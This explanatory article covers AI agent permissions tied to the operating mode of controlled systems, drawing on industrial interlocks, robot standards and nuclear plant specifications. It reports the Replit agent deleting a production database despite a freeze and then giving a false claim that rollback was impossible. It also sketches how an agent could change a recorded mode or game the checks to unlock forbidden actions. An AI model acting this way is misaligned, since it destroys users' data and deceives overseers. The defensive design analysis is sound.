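# Making an AI Agent's Permissions Depend on the Operating Mode of the System It Controls

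## What is a mode-dependent action constraint?

A mode-dependent action constraint is a rule that permits or forbids an action according to the operating mode of the system that the action affects. For example, restoring a database from a backup is the right response when an outage has destroyed the data, but on an ordinary working day it overwrites everything customers have entered since the backup. Industrial plants have long built such rules into their equipment as interlocks, mechanisms that block or force an action regardless of who gives the command. The problem now also concerns AI agents, which are AI systems that act by calling tools or issuing commands, because companies let them work directly on databases, cloud infrastructure and laboratory instruments.

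### The Replit code freeze

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit's coding agent, which writes software from plain-language descriptions. Lemkin is the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses. He had declared a "code and action freeze", which Fortune (2025) describes as a measure to prevent any change to production systems, the ones that hold live data. During the freeze the agent deleted the production database. SaaStr puts the loss at 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

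heise's *Artificial intelligence*, a German news report, describes the technical steps. Lemkin's directive, in the agent's guidance file replit.md, was to make no changes without explicit permission and to show every proposed change first. The agent nevertheless ran `npm run db:push`, a command that in projects of this kind usually updates the database's structure to match the definitions in the code. Preview, testing and production all shared one database, so a command from a development session affected live data. The agent later attributed the command to panic at a database that "appeared empty". That explanation deserves little weight, because a language model generated it after the event and the same agent also wrongly stated that no rollback was possible. Lemkin tried the rollback and it worked, according to the posts quoted in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's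 production database* (2025).

The freeze appears to have been only an instruction to the agent. Lemkin repeated it eleven times in capital letters, and SaaStr says enforcing a true freeze was "simply impossible" within Replit's architecture at the time. When he tried again on July 20, the agent broke the new freeze within seconds, by his account in The Register. SaaStr was the injured party and had reason to put the matter strongly. But Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion, called it unacceptable and acknowledged the complaint about the code freeze. He promised a planning-only mode and a separation of development from production databases, but did not point to a working freeze, as he presumably would have if Replit had one.

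Replit has since replaced the instruction with a technical barrier. According to its current documentation, the agent cannot modify the production database and can read live data only through a read-only copy. Changes to the structure of the development database reach production when the user publishes the app and approves them. This would have prevented the deletion. However, the ban is the same during normal operation and during an outage, when somebody has to repair the production data and the agent cannot, so it is not a mode-dependent rule.

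### Terms and notation

A database is a stateful system, meaning that its response to an action depends on its current state, which earlier actions and events have changed. A mode is a named set of system states in which the same rules about permitted actions apply. A state condition, which is a test on measured or recorded facts, determines whether the system counts as in a given mode.

This use of the word "mode" comes from software engineering for aircraft and nuclear plants. *Automated Consistency Checking of Requirements Specifications*, a 1996 paper by Heitmeyer, Jeffords and Labaw of the US Naval Research Laboratory, describes a mode as a name for a logical expression that would otherwise recur throughout a specification. Its example is a system that adds coolant to a reactor core when water pressure falls too low. Engineers define three modes, TooLow, Permitted and High, and write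 the rules in terms of those instead of repeating the pressure thresholds in every rule. The system must always be in one of the three. Earlier specifications were not always this strict. In the original requirements for the A-7 aircraft, the weapons mode had no value when the pilot had no weapon allocated, so a later revision added a mode called None.

Aviation researchers define modes by behavior instead of states. *Mode Confusion Analysis of a Flight Guidance System Using Formal Methods* (Joshi, Miller and Heimdahl, 2003) cites a definition by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson and colleagues of a mode as a "mutually exclusive set of system behaviors". Both definitions treat modes as exclusive, but an aircraft has a lateral mode and a vertical mode at the same time, so modes are exclusive only within a family. A system with one family of four modes and another of three has twelve combinations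 for its rules to cover.

The minimal notation needs three sets and two functions:

- *S* is the set of states the system can be in.
- *M* is the set of modes.
- *A* is the set of actions an agent may propose.
- μ: *S* → *M* assigns every state exactly one mode.
- *P*: *M* × *A* → {permit, deny} is the permission table.

An action *a* proposed in state *s* may run only if *P*(μ(*s*), *a*) = permit. The constraint on *a* is mode-dependent when the table entry for *a* differs between at least two modes. If the entry is the same in every mode, the constraint is an ordinary fixed permission.

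States in *S* must include more than physical or digital measurements. The rows in a database don't show that its owner has declared a freeze, so the state must also record the declaration in a form that a program can read. A state condition can also test the wrong fact. On Replit, a developer who sees `REPLIT_ENVIRONMENT=production` in a command shell might conclude that the shell is connected to the production database. According to Replit's documentation, that variable describes Replit's own platform, and a published app is marked by `REPLIT_DEPLOYMENT=1` instead. A state condition based on the first variable would give the wrong answer. An agent can also make the opposite mistake and treat a production system as a test copy.

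The policy checker is the program that applies the table. It runs outside the agent and checks each proposed action against the policy before the action takes effect. It computes the mode from facts about *s*, not from *s* itself, so the computed mode may differ from the real one. This can lead to two kinds of error. A false permit occurs when a rule allows an action that should have been blocked in the system's real state. A false denial occurs when a rule blocks an action that was right or needed in that state.

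### A database with four modes

Consider a database service with four modes. In Normal, it serves customers. In Migrating, engineers are changing its structure, or schema. In Frozen, its owner has declared that nothing may change. In Recovering, data are lost or damaged and the task is to get them back. The agent can propose five actions: read records, write new or changed records, alter the schema, restore a backup, and delete records. One reasonable policy fills the twenty cells like this:

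| Mode | Read | Write | Alter schema | Restore backup | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | permit | permit | deny | deny | permit |
| Migrating | permit | deny | permit | deny | deny |
| Frozen | permit | deny | deny | deny | deny |
| Recovering | permit | deny | deny | permit | deny |

Other owners would fill in some cells differently. Here, writes are blocked during a migration because a record could land in a table whose columns are about to change. Restores are blocked too, because they would discard the half-finished migration. If the migration has failed and a restore is needed, the service should first move to Recovering. In Recovering, writes are blocked because the restore would overwrite them, and deletions are blocked because the damaged records may be the only evidence of what was lost.

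The modes in the table cannot all be ranked from lax to strict. Recovering permits a restore that Normal forbids but forbids writes and deletions that Normal permits, so neither is stricter than the other. Migrating is the only mode in which the schema may change. Only Frozen has a clear rank. It is the strictest mode, because every other mode permits everything Frozen permits and something more.

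When modes can't be ranked from lax to strict, a checker that has the wrong mode can be too lax about some actions and too strict about others. Suppose the database is in Normal but the checker has recorded Recovering. The checker will allow a restore that wipes out recent data, which is a false permit. It will also refuse deletions and the ordinary writes that customers depend on, which are two false denials. A checker that falls back to Frozen whenever it is unsure will never cause a false permit under this table, but it will refuse the restore in a real outage.

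A rule that ignores the mode must treat each action the same way in every mode. Reading is permitted in all four modes, but each of the other four actions is permitted in exactly one, so always denying it gets one cell wrong and always permitting it gets three wrong. The best such rule therefore permits reading and denies everything else. It is wrong in four of the twenty cells, all false denials, and leaves the agent able only to read. Applying the Normal row in every mode would get eight cells wrong, six of them false permits.

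Ordinary access control is a rule of this mode-blind kind. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) defines a policy more generally, as a function that takes four inputs and returns the probability that an action violates the policy. The inputs are the agent, the steps it has taken so far, the action it proposes, and a shared record of facts that no single agent's history contains. Access control is a simple case that typically uses only the agent's identity and the type of action. The permission table above would be another simple case, with outputs of 0 and 1 and the mode supplied through the shared record. In the paper's own examples, that record holds facts such as which agents have touched which confidential data, so the condition of the controlled system would be an addition. Policy languages, the formal languages in which people write permissions for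 a program to evaluate, vary in how readily they accept such an addition.

A policy can be wrong even when the mode is identified correctly, because the same action can be safe in one state and harmful in another state of the same mode. In Recovering, restoring from an intact backup repairs the service, but restoring from a corrupted one may damage it beyond repair. No single entry in the cell for restores in Recovering is right for both. The owner can split the mode in two or attach a further condition to the cell. Either change makes the policy more precise but adds a test on recorded facts, and that test can be wrong. A fifth mode would also add five cells and at least one state condition.

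### The agent's own permission setting

Makers of coding agents also use the word "mode" for something else, a setting that fixes how much the agent may do without asking. Anthropic's Claude Code has several of these modes. In Manual it asks the user before most edits and commands, in acceptEdits it edits files without asking, in plan it researches and proposes changes, and in bypassPermissions it skips nearly all prompts. OpenAI's Codex has read-only, workspace-write and danger-full-access, and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* recommends read-only for users who want to chat or plan without changing anything. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) presents a research system in which the model only proposes actions and the host application authorizes them. Its permission modes also govern the agent's session.

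All of these settings reflect how far a person trusts the agent with the task and carry no information about the database. A user changes the setting in Claude Code with a keystroke, and it stays the same when the database goes from Normal to Frozen. The two kinds of mode are independent, and an action should run only if both allow it. An agent with full autonomy should not write to a Frozen database, and an agent in a planning session should not restore a backup even when the database is in Recovering, because nobody has delegated that step.

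Planning settings are a poor substitute for a freeze. SaaStr welcomed the planning-only mode that Replit promised after the incident but doubted that it would enforce a freeze. Claude Code's plan mode shows why that doubt is reasonable. In most sessions, it blocks edits to source files until the user approves the plan, but depending on the configuration, some shell commands can run once a second model, acting as a classifier, has approved them. If the shell can reach a database, plan mode alone does not guarantee that the database stays unchanged.

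### Instructions and enforced rules

The line in replit.md and a rule in a policy checker can have identical wording but work differently. An instruction becomes part of the text the model uses to work out its next step. An agent with the freeze in its instructions will propose fewer changes, which is useful, but the instruction can't block a change the agent proposes anyway. Kaptein and colleagues draw the same distinction between voluntary compliance, where the agent chooses to consult the policy and may skip the step, and enforced compliance, where no action can run without passing the check. Anthropic also separates the two in its documentation for Claude Code. Instructions in a prompt or in CLAUDE.md, a guidance file much like replit.md, shape what the model tries to do, while permission rules are "enforced by Claude Code, not by the model".

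This kind of enforcement does not by itself make a rule mode-dependent. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then rules that ask the user, then allow rules, and applies the first match, so an allow rule cannot create an exception to a deny rule. If an administrator denies the restore command because the database is usually in Normal mode, adding a rule that allows restores during an outage will have no effect. Someone has to remove the deny rule when the mode changes and put it back afterwards, or replace it with a hook, a small program that Claude Code runs before each tool call and that could look up the current mode.

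Enforcing a rule also requires recognizing the action. A permission table lists general actions such as "alter schema", but an agent issues specific commands, so each command must be matched to an action. Claude Code's rules for shell commands compare text, so a rule against commands that begin with `git push` does not catch `git -C . push`, which does the same thing. Anthropic warns that such a rule is not a security boundary around the program. The command in the Replit incident, `db:push`, would also have been hard to classify, because its name and usual purpose put it under "alter schema" but that day it deleted data. A checker that classified it only as a schema change would have blocked it in Frozen, where schema changes and deletion are both forbidden, but allowed it in Migrating, where schema changes are allowed and deletion is forbidden.

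## How do industrial interlocks tie permitted actions to the operating mode?

Engineers use three mechanisms to build mode-dependent constraints into industrial equipment, and these differ mainly in when they act. A permissive is a condition that must be true before an action may start. An interlock can also act while the equipment is running. A safety trip is an interlock that shuts equipment down and keeps it down until someone resets it.

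Manufacturers use different names for the types of interlock. The German industrial controller maker Beckhoff uses Permit, Interlock and Protect in its documentation, *Locking*. If a running motor loses its Permit, it keeps running, but nobody can restart it once it has stopped. An Interlock moves the motor to its safe position at once. Protect does the same and requires a manual reset afterwards.

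The policy checker for the four-mode database, like a permissive, tests each action once, before the action runs. Suppose a schema change starts in Migrating and is still running when the owner declares a freeze. Only an interlock could stop it then, and someone would have to decide beforehand whether stopping halfway does more harm than finishing.

### One pump from start to shutdown

The US rules for offshore oil and gas production, published in the eCFR, apply all three mechanisms to pumps. The rule on seabed pumps sets detailed start conditions, and the rule on surface pumps specifies how a low-pressure trip should behave during start-up. A pump that meets both rules might push oil through a pipeline to a platform, where a boarding shutdown valve can close off the flow. If the pump ran against a closed valve, the pressure could exceed the pipeline's rating.

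Before the pump can start, the boarding valve, the isolation valve upstream of the pump and every automated valve downstream must be open. Measurements such as temperature, vibration and suction flow must be within their limits. The only alternative the rule allows for the measurements is for people to watch them continuously from a control station where they can shut the system in.

The boarding valve is also an interlock, because the pump may not start or run while the valve is closed. Whenever the pump is in service, at least two independent pressure sensors upstream and two downstream must be working. An abnormal reading stops the pump and closes its inlet valve and a further safety valve.

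| Stage | Conditions that apply | If a condition fails |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | Valves open on both sides; measurements within limits | The pump cannot start |
| Starting | Boarding valve open; high-pressure trip active; low-pressure trip inactive for up to 45 seconds | The pump stops |
| Running | Boarding valve open; high-pressure and low-pressure trips active | The pump stops |
| Tripped | All the start conditions again | The pump cannot restart |

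A trip closes the inlet valve, and an open inlet valve is one of the start conditions. The pump therefore can't restart by itself when the pressure returns to normal.

Interlocks can force actions as well as block them. On platforms, an emergency shutdown must automatically start any new firewater pump. The same rules require most diesel engines to have a device that shuts them down if they run too fast, but exempt the engines of firewater pumps, presumably because wrongly stopping the pump during a fire would be worse than wrecking an engine.

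### Why the low-pressure trip is inactive during start-up

Low pressure in the discharge line of a running pump often means the line is leaking. Under the US rules, the low-pressure sensor must trip at no more than 15 percent or 5 psi, whichever is greater, below the line's lowest operating pressure. If that pressure is 200 psi, the trip point must be 170 psi or higher. A stopped pump may have almost no pressure in its discharge line, and the pressure cannot rise until the pump runs, so an active trip would prevent the pump from ever starting.

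Engineers therefore suspend the trip automatically at every start. Ending the suspension is harder, and the rules recognize three designs:

- Class B logic uses a fixed timer, typically under 15 seconds and never more than 45.
- Class C logic waits until the pressure has reached the trip point and stabilized.
- Class B/C logic combines the two.

If the trip becomes active only after pressure builds up, it won't stop a pump that starts into a burst line, which is when it matters most. The pressure never builds up, so the trip stays inactive and the pump keeps spilling oil. For that reason, the rules require people to monitor a Class C device until the pump is in full service. A timer alone can leave the trip inactive after the pressure has already come up.

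For surface pumps, the trip must go into service when the pressure passes the trip point or within 45 seconds, whichever is sooner. This limits the false permit to 45 seconds, but it also shuts down a healthy pump that needs a minute to build pressure.

The control system cannot identify the mode from pressure alone, because a reading of 100 psi is normal ten seconds after the pump starts but grounds for a shutdown an hour later. It must also record when the pump started and whether the trip has become active. Once the trip is active, a fall in pressure must stop the pump rather than return it to Starting, or the system would treat every large leak as a start-up.

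Some start-ups take much longer than 45 seconds. Control Engineering's *When should you bypass your safety system?*, an older trade article by a Siemens employee, describes a gas drier whose safety system shuts it down when four of six temperature sensors fall below 110 °F. Low temperatures indicate saturated drying granules, but they also occur whenever the drier starts cold. In the manual procedure, operators bypass all six sensors and raise the gas flow in steps. They restore each sensor once it has stayed above 110 °F for 20 seconds. If that does not happen within ten minutes, they must shut the drier down.

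The article proposes moving the ten-minute limit into the safety system. An operator would press one button to suspend the trip, and the safety system would shut the drier down if the temperatures had not settled within ten minutes. The article argues that start-ups are the most dangerous periods and that operators have the least attention to spare during them. Siemens sells the kind of software the article recommends, so the article may overstate how easy this change is. The principle is sound, and the offshore rules use it for shorter delays.

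A start-up bypass should also be narrow. A gas burner can't be lit unless the safety system briefly ignores the missing main flame and lets the fuel valves open. In the article's design, the pilot flame must still be burning before the system does this.

The pump rule could apply to the database almost unchanged. Permission to restore a backup could end when the data pass an integrity check or after a fixed time, whichever comes first. Without the time limit, a recovery that never succeeds would leave the permission in place indefinitely.

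### A certified mode selector, step by step

The pump's modes follow from measurements and a timer. On many machines a person chooses the mode with a switch, and the control program has to check the switch's signals before acting on them. Manufacturers supply a standard component for this, a function block called SF_ModeSelector, which follows a specification by the industry association PLCopen. A function block is a ready-made piece of controller program with fixed inputs and outputs. The certified version in CODESYS's *SF_ModeSelector* handles up to eight modes and works as follows:

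1. When the block becomes active, all eight mode outputs are false. No mode is in force, and this is the block's safe state.
2. Each position of the switch has its own input. The operator turns the switch, and exactly one input should become true.
3. The operator confirms the choice with a separate signal, for example from a button. The matching output then becomes true. The block responds only to a change from false to true, so a button that is stuck down cannot confirm anything.
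4. A further input, often wired to a key switch, can lock the mode. Turning the selector then has no effect.
5. If the operator turns the selector while it is unlocked, all outputs become false at once. The new mode takes effect only after another confirmation.

Designers can replace the confirmation in steps 3 and 5 with automatic acceptance, but CODESYS advises this only if starting the safety controller cannot create a hazard.

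Two or more true inputs produce an error immediately. If no input is true, the block waits for a set time before producing an error. PLCnext's *Functional description* explains that a mechanical switch briefly opens all its contacts while it turns. According to PLCnext's *Fault avoidance*, if this time is too short, every turn of the switch produces an error, and if it is too long, the block does not reliably detect missing signals. Resetting the error returns the block to its safe state with no mode selected.

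Giving each mode its own input lets the block detect wiring faults. A broken wire in the selected position leaves no input true, and a short circuit between two wires can make two inputs true. A healthy switch never stays in either condition. Three wires could encode eight modes as binary numbers, but a broken wire could then turn one valid mode into another. A database that stores its mode as a single word also lacks this protection, because an incorrect "Normal" looks exactly like a correct one.

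PLCnext's *Implementation of safety requirements from applicable standards* describes using a logical AND to combine each mode output with that mode's functions, so that a false output disables them. A detected fault therefore disables the functions of every mode. The design fails closed, meaning it denies actions when the facts needed to judge them are missing or contradictory. This suits a machine that is safe when stopped, but a database designed this way would reject its customers' writes whenever the mode signal failed.

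The block does not check its inputs while the mode is locked, so a wire that breaks during that time goes unnoticed until somebody unlocks the selector. According to PLCnext, the block also cannot ensure that the application carries out the selected mode. More importantly, a valid signal shows only the switch's position. If an operator selects automatic operation while a colleague is inside the machine's fence, the input is valid even though the mode is wrong.

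### Robots with a person inside the fence

Standards for machines and robots address part of this problem by giving each mode its own safeguards. ISO 12100, the general standard on machine safety, requires a dedicated mode when a machine must run with a guard open. Selecting that mode must disable all other modes. In that mode, dangerous parts may move only while a person holds down a control, and the designer must reduce the risk further, for example by limiting the speed.

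ISO 10218, revised in 2025, applies this approach to industrial robots. ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* describes a mode selector switch that locks in each position and allows only one mode per position. Access codes can replace the switch. The standard sets requirements for an automatic mode and two manual modes, one at reduced speed and one at high speed.

In a typical fenced cell in automatic mode, the robot may move at full speed, people stay outside, and opening the gate triggers a protective stop. In manual reduced-speed mode, a technician may stand inside the fence to teach the robot its movements, but the robot may move no faster than 250 millimeters per second, according to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*. The technician holds an enabling device, a switch that stops the robot when released. As with Normal and Recovering in the database, neither mode is simply stricter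 than the other, because manual mode lets a person into the cell but doesn't permit full speed.

Selecting a mode does not by itself make the robot obey that mode's speed limit. In KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* (2024), an interview about the draft standard, one of the automation company's safety specialists says that the speed of Class II robots must be safely monitored in manual reduced-speed mode. Class II covers all industrial robots except very weak ones. If a programming error causes a full-speed command in this mode, the monitoring can stop the robot even though the ordinary controller has accepted the command.

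The gate provides a similar check on the mode. If the selector is set to automatic but the technician has left the gate open, the robot stops because the gate should be closed in that mode. If the gate has closed behind the technician, its signal is the same as in normal automatic operation, so the cell needs another safeguard, such as a sensor that detects people. These checks work only when they measure something that would be different if the mode were wrong.

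These rules can also apply to laboratory robots. The second part of the standard, which covers complete robot applications, excludes medical uses but does not count laboratory automation as medical (ISO, 2025).

### PackML combines modes with machine states

The operating mode alone may not be enough to determine whether a command makes sense. A packaging machine in production mode may be waiting to start, running, or paused because it has run out of cardboard, and a start command is useful only in the first case. PackML, an interface standard that began in the packaging industry, therefore uses both a mode and a machine state. The OPC Foundation, which maintains the OPC standards for industrial data exchange, defines a mode in its *PackML Overview* as an ordered subset of states and commands. Common modes are Producing, Maintenance and Manual. Schneider Electric's *Operation Modes* lists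 17 possible states.

OPC Foundation's *PackMLExecuteStateMachineType* covers the twelve states between resetting a machine and completing a job. Its main commands work as follows:

| Command | State in which it works | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Idle | Starting, then Execute |
| Hold | Execute | Holding, then Held |
| Unhold | Held | Unholding, then Execute |
| Suspend | Execute | Suspending, then Suspended |
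| Unsuspend | Suspended | Unsuspending, then Execute |
| ToComplete | Execute | Completing, then Complete |
| Reset | Complete | Resetting, then Idle |

Hold and Suspend both pause production. A machine holds because of an internal condition, such as low material, and suspends because of an external one, such as a blockage downstream. The OPC version also lets Hold work from five more states, in preparation for possible extensions of PackML. That makes 12 of the 84 combinations of seven commands and twelve states effective. In the other 72, the command triggers no transition.

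The mode then removes some of these combinations. Maintenance has no Suspended or Complete state, so Suspend, Unsuspend and ToComplete do not apply in that mode. The meaning of a state can also change with the mode. A machine in Execute carries out the activity of the selected mode, so it makes products in production mode but does something else in maintenance mode.

This approach suits the corrupted backup in the database example. Without adding a mode, the owner could divide Recovering into two states, one for an unchecked backup and one for a verified backup, and allow restores only in the second. The other rules for Recovering would stay the same. However, the number of combinations to review grows quickly. Three modes make 51 combinations if every mode uses all 17 states, and that doesn't count the individual commands.

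PackML also restricts changes of mode. Schneider Electric's *FB_ModeManager* checks each request against a definition that lists the states in every mode and the states from which a change is permitted. Beckhoff's *FB_PMLUnitModeManager* has preset barriers for the production, maintenance and manual modes that prevent a machine from changing mode from an unsuitable state. These checks do not determine who may request a change. PackML coordinates machines but does not replace the safeguards that protect people from them. Beckhoff warns that some mode changes may also need hardware barriers or safety equipment, particularly between manual and production modes.

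### Why safety logic is separate from control logic

The ordinary controller keeps a process at the desired pressure, temperature or speed. A separate safety system stops the process when a measurement goes beyond a limit. Control Engineering describes the safety system as a layer of protection above both the controller and the operators.

The benefit is clearest when the controller receives wrong data. Suppose its pressure sensor is stuck at 200 psi while the real pressure in the pump's discharge line climbs. The controller would not slow the pump, and a high-pressure trip that used the same sensor would not stop it. A trip with its own sensor would measure the rise and stop the pump. The US offshore rules therefore prohibit new installations from using the same sensing points for process control and for safety devices.

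The rules add a further layer that needs no program, a pressure relief valve that can release the pressure mechanically if both the controller and the high-pressure trip fail. The trip must act before the valve, with a set point at least 5 percent or 5 psi lower, whichever is greater. Electronic emergency shutdown stations must also have wiring that accounts for faults. One accepted design keeps the circuit energized in normal operation and triggers a shutdown when the current stops, so a cut wire causes a shutdown instead of silently disabling the button.

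Separation also keeps the safety logic small enough to test thoroughly. For seabed pumps, the operator must test the shutdown every quarter and run a complete function test, including a full shutdown, after any software or equipment change that affects the pump. Testing an ordinary control program this way would be much harder because it must handle every production target and routine adjustment.

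Separation does not protect against an error that both systems share. If an engineer miscalculates the pressure limit and enters it in both, both will enforce the wrong limit, even if their sensors are independent. A safety program can also lose some independence by taking signals from the ordinary controller. In that case, PLCnext recommends additional measures, such as requiring a separate start command after a reset.

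An AI agent that controls a plant would replace the operator or the ordinary controller. A pressure trip would still work as it did before, because it responds only to the pressure. A policy checker would not be independent of the agent in this way if it read the database's mode from a record that the agent could edit.

### Interlocks that an operator can override

An authorized person can override some interlocks. OPC 30020, a specification for communication between seabed equipment and the control system on the platform, makes the override part of the command. OPC Foundation's *Interlocks* describes two types. Process interlocks depend on the particular oil field and often come from the customer or a regulator. For example, one prevents a crossover valve from opening while two master valves are open. Product interlocks protect the equipment, for instance by preventing a valve from opening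 when hydraulic pressure is low, and operators typically cannot override them.

OPC Foundation's *MDISValveObjectType* specifies how interlocks work for a valve. Each valve can report four kinds of interlock, which differ in whether they block opening or closing and whether an operator can defeat them. Every active interlock must have a variable that describes it, so the operator can find out what is blocking the command. The valve can also set a separate flag when it rejects a command.

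The command to move a valve includes the direction and two arguments that affect interlocks. Setting `OverrideInterlock` to true overrides any interlock marked as defeatable. Setting `ShutdownRequest` to true marks the command as part of a shutdown and overrides even the non-defeatable interlocks. The specification warns that this can damage the seabed system and makes the platform's control system and its operator responsible for the shutdown. This override is reasonable in an emergency, when closing a well may matter more than saving a valve, but during normal operation it could damage equipment needlessly.

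The command's definition includes no check that a shutdown is in progress. The seabed system receives a true or false value from the caller, and access controls have to ensure that only suitable people can send it. If an agent could send these commands, a policy checker that looked only at the action "close valve" would miss the two override arguments, which matter most. It would have to check both and compare a shutdown request with independent evidence of the plant's mode. The owner can also configure a server to ignore individual arguments, which would let an agent move valves but not override their interlocks.

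## Who may change the mode or suspend a rule?

A mode-dependent rule protects a system only if the agent cannot choose the mode. In the four-mode database, the agent may restore a backup in Recovering mode but not in Frozen mode. An agent that can change the recorded mode from Frozen to Recovering can therefore give itself permission to restore a backup, even if the policy checker applies the table correctly.

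Locking the record does not fully solve this, because an agent can also change the system's real state. Normal mode permits deletion, and a database that has lost data belongs in Recovering mode. Without violating the table at any step, an agent could delete records in Normal, wait until the checker detects the loss, and then restore an old backup over everything customers have entered since that backup was made.

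A change of mode therefore needs its own permission. These permissions form a second table, *Q*: *M* × *M* × *U* → {permit, deny}, where *U* is the set of people and programs that may ask for a change. The entry *Q*(Frozen, Recovering, agent) determines whether the agent may move the database from Frozen to Recovering. US nuclear plants have used rules on mode changes for decades, and their regulator has had to loosen those rules more than once.

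### The six modes of a pressurized-water reactor

The license of every US nuclear power plant includes technical specifications, which set out what equipment must work and what operators must do when it doesn't. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) publishes standard versions for the main reactor designs. One of these, NRC's *Westinghouse STS*, covers Westinghouse's pressurized-water reactors and defines six modes for a reactor with fuel in its vessel:

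| Mode | Name | k-eff | Power | Coolant temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Power operation | 0.99 or more | Above 5% | No limit |
| 2 | Startup | 0.99 or more | 5% or less | No limit |
| 3 | Hot standby | Below 0.99 | No limit | 350 °F or more |
| 4 | Hot shutdown | Below 0.99 | No limit | Between 200 and 350 °F |
| 5 | Cold shutdown | Below 0.99 | No limit | 200 °F or less |
| 6 | Refueling | No limit | No limit | No limit |

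The quantity k-eff is the ratio of the number of neutrons at the end of one cycle of the chain reaction to the number that began it. The reaction sustains itself when k-eff is 1 and dies away when it is below 1. A reactor is in Mode 6 when at least one of the bolts that hold down the vessel's lid is not fully tensioned. The temperatures are standard values that a plant may replace with its own.

The reactor's physical condition determines its mode, whereas operators select a robot's mode with a switch. Operators move the reactor from Mode 5 to Mode 4 by letting the coolant heat up past 200 °F, so a rule about entering Mode 4 is a rule about heating the reactor. Nobody can get around it by editing a record.

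### Applicability and completion times

Each minimum requirement in the specifications is called a limiting condition for operation, or LCO. Its "applicability" line lists the modes in which operators must meet it. The LCO on control rod alignment applies in Modes 1 and 2. The LCO on shutdown margin, which measures how far the reactor is from a self-sustaining reaction, applies in Modes 3, 4 and 5 and in the part of Mode 2 where k-eff is below 1. So moving toward shutdown removes some requirements and adds others.

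Some applicability lines name an activity instead of a mode. For example, the LCO on the water level in the spent fuel pool applies whenever workers move irradiated fuel there. If the level is too low, the right response is to stop moving fuel. *Limiting Condition for Operation (LCO) Applicability*, the explanatory text for the U.S. EPR reactor design, points out that shutting down the reactor has no safety benefit in this case.

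When a plant breaks an LCO, the specifications list required actions, each with a completion time, and usually don't require an immediate shutdown. In one of NRC's worked examples, a plant with one broken pump has seven days to repair it. If the repair takes longer, operators must bring the reactor to Mode 3 within 6 hours and Mode 5 within 36 hours. Both periods start together, so a crew that reaches Mode 3 after 3 hours has 33 hours left to reach Mode 5.

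The specifications include a general rule for combinations of failures that their writers did not foresee. For example, if a second pump fails and the LCO has no entry for two broken pumps, operators must begin preparing for shutdown within an hour and reach Mode 3 within 7 hours, Mode 4 within 13 and Mode 5 within 37.

The completion time normally starts when a senior licensed operator on shift determines that the plant does not meet the LCO, so a fault that nobody has noticed has no deadline. Deadlines can also fail when faults alternate. Suppose a plant has two safety functions, X and Y, each with redundant sets of equipment (called trains) that can each do the job. One of X's trains fails, and the crew has seven days to repair it. Before that deadline, one of Y's trains fails too, and the crew has 72 hours to repair it. They repair X, but it loses a train again before they have repaired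 Y. If this continues, the plant can meet every individual deadline without ever having both functions fully working. The standard specifications address this possibility by requiring plants to limit the total time for any unbroken run of such failures.

### Entering a mode with equipment out of service

A completion time gives operators a grace period when equipment fails in a mode that requires it. LCO 3.0.4 covers equipment that is already out of service when operators want to enter a mode that requires it. Without such a rule, a plant could start up with a broken pump and use the seven-day grace period as ordinary operating time.

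In the NRC's *Sections 3.0 and 4.0 of the Standard Technical Specifications* (1987), a letter to all operators of this general type of reactor, the regulator concluded that an early version of the rule unduly restricted operation. The rule could delay a plant's start-up even when the required actions made it safe enough to run indefinitely with a component out of service. The NRC proposed allowing the mode change in those cases.

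The same letter dealt with a more dangerous problem in a companion rule, which prohibited operators from entering a mode until they had done the tests it requires. If a fault forced the plant to shut down while a test for the next mode was overdue, the rule prohibited the mode change needed for the shutdown. The NRC wrote that blocking such a change could upset the plant and challenge its safety systems. Both rules now exempt mode changes that are needed to comply with required actions or are part of a shutdown.

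The industry still considered LCO 3.0.4 too restrictive, because a repair that overran could hold up a start-up even when the risk was low. Its Technical Specification Task Force proposed a change known as TSTF-359. According to the revision history in TSTF's *Increase Flexibility in MODE Restraints* (2002), the first draft dates from August 1999. The NRC's questions led to several rounds of revision, and the change is now part of the standard specifications. A plant that does not meet an LCO may enter a mode where the LCO applies in three cases:

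- The required actions allow it to stay in that mode indefinitely.
- It has assessed the risk, found the change acceptable and taken any measures needed to manage the risk.
- The individual specification contains an explicit allowance.

NRC (2002), the notice that set out the proposal for public comment, gives an example of the second case. Operators want to start up a plant that is in Mode 5, but one of its two trains of component cooling water is broken. The LCO requires both trains in Modes 1 to 4 and allows 72 hours to restore one. The plant may enter Mode 4 if its managers have completed the risk assessment and can reasonably expect to finish the repair in time. If they don't finish it in time, the plant must return to Mode 5. If both trains are broken, the plant may not leave Mode 5, because the LCO contains no entry for that condition.

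The argument for the change is that the old specifications already let a plant run at full power for 72 hours with one train broken, and for most equipment, passing through the lower modes with the same fault is no more dangerous. This doesn't hold for equipment that matters more at low power, either because certain accidents are more likely then or because fewer backup systems are available, so the notice excludes such equipment. A Westinghouse plant may not use a risk assessment to move up into any mode without a required emergency diesel generator, or to enter Mode 4 without a high-head safety injection train, which pumps water into the reactor at high pressure.

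The NRC measures the temporary risk with a simple formula:

*p* = (*R*₁ − *R*₀) × *d*

Here *R*₀ is the normal yearly frequency of core damage, *R*₁ is the frequency with the equipment permanently out of service, and *d* is the time spent in that condition, in years. If *R*₀ were 2 in 100,000 and *R*₁ were 10 in 100,000 (invented figures), 72 hours in that condition would add about 0.66 in a million to the probability of core damage. Plants averaged 2.1 start-ups a year at the time, so using the full 72 hours at every start-up would add about 1.4 in a million per year, or 7 percent of the normal risk. The exclusions limit *R*₁, and the completion times limit *d*.

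The weak point is that the plant managers who approve the mode change also want the plant to start earning money again. The NRC relies on inspections and on a performance indicator that counts unplanned power changes. The indicator discourages managers from starting up when they may have to shut down again. Starting up without any assessment violates the specifications, but according to the explanatory text for the U.S. EPR, these assessments "do not have to be documented", which makes a poor one hard to detect afterwards. A policy checker can easily avoid this problem by recording the reason for every mode change.

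### Why the most shut-down mode is not always the safest

For many faults, the specifications used to require operators to take the reactor to cold shutdown, Mode 5. The reasoning was that most serious accidents are impossible or much milder in a cold reactor at low pressure. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, the NRC and plant operators recognized that accidents during shutdown could also be significant.

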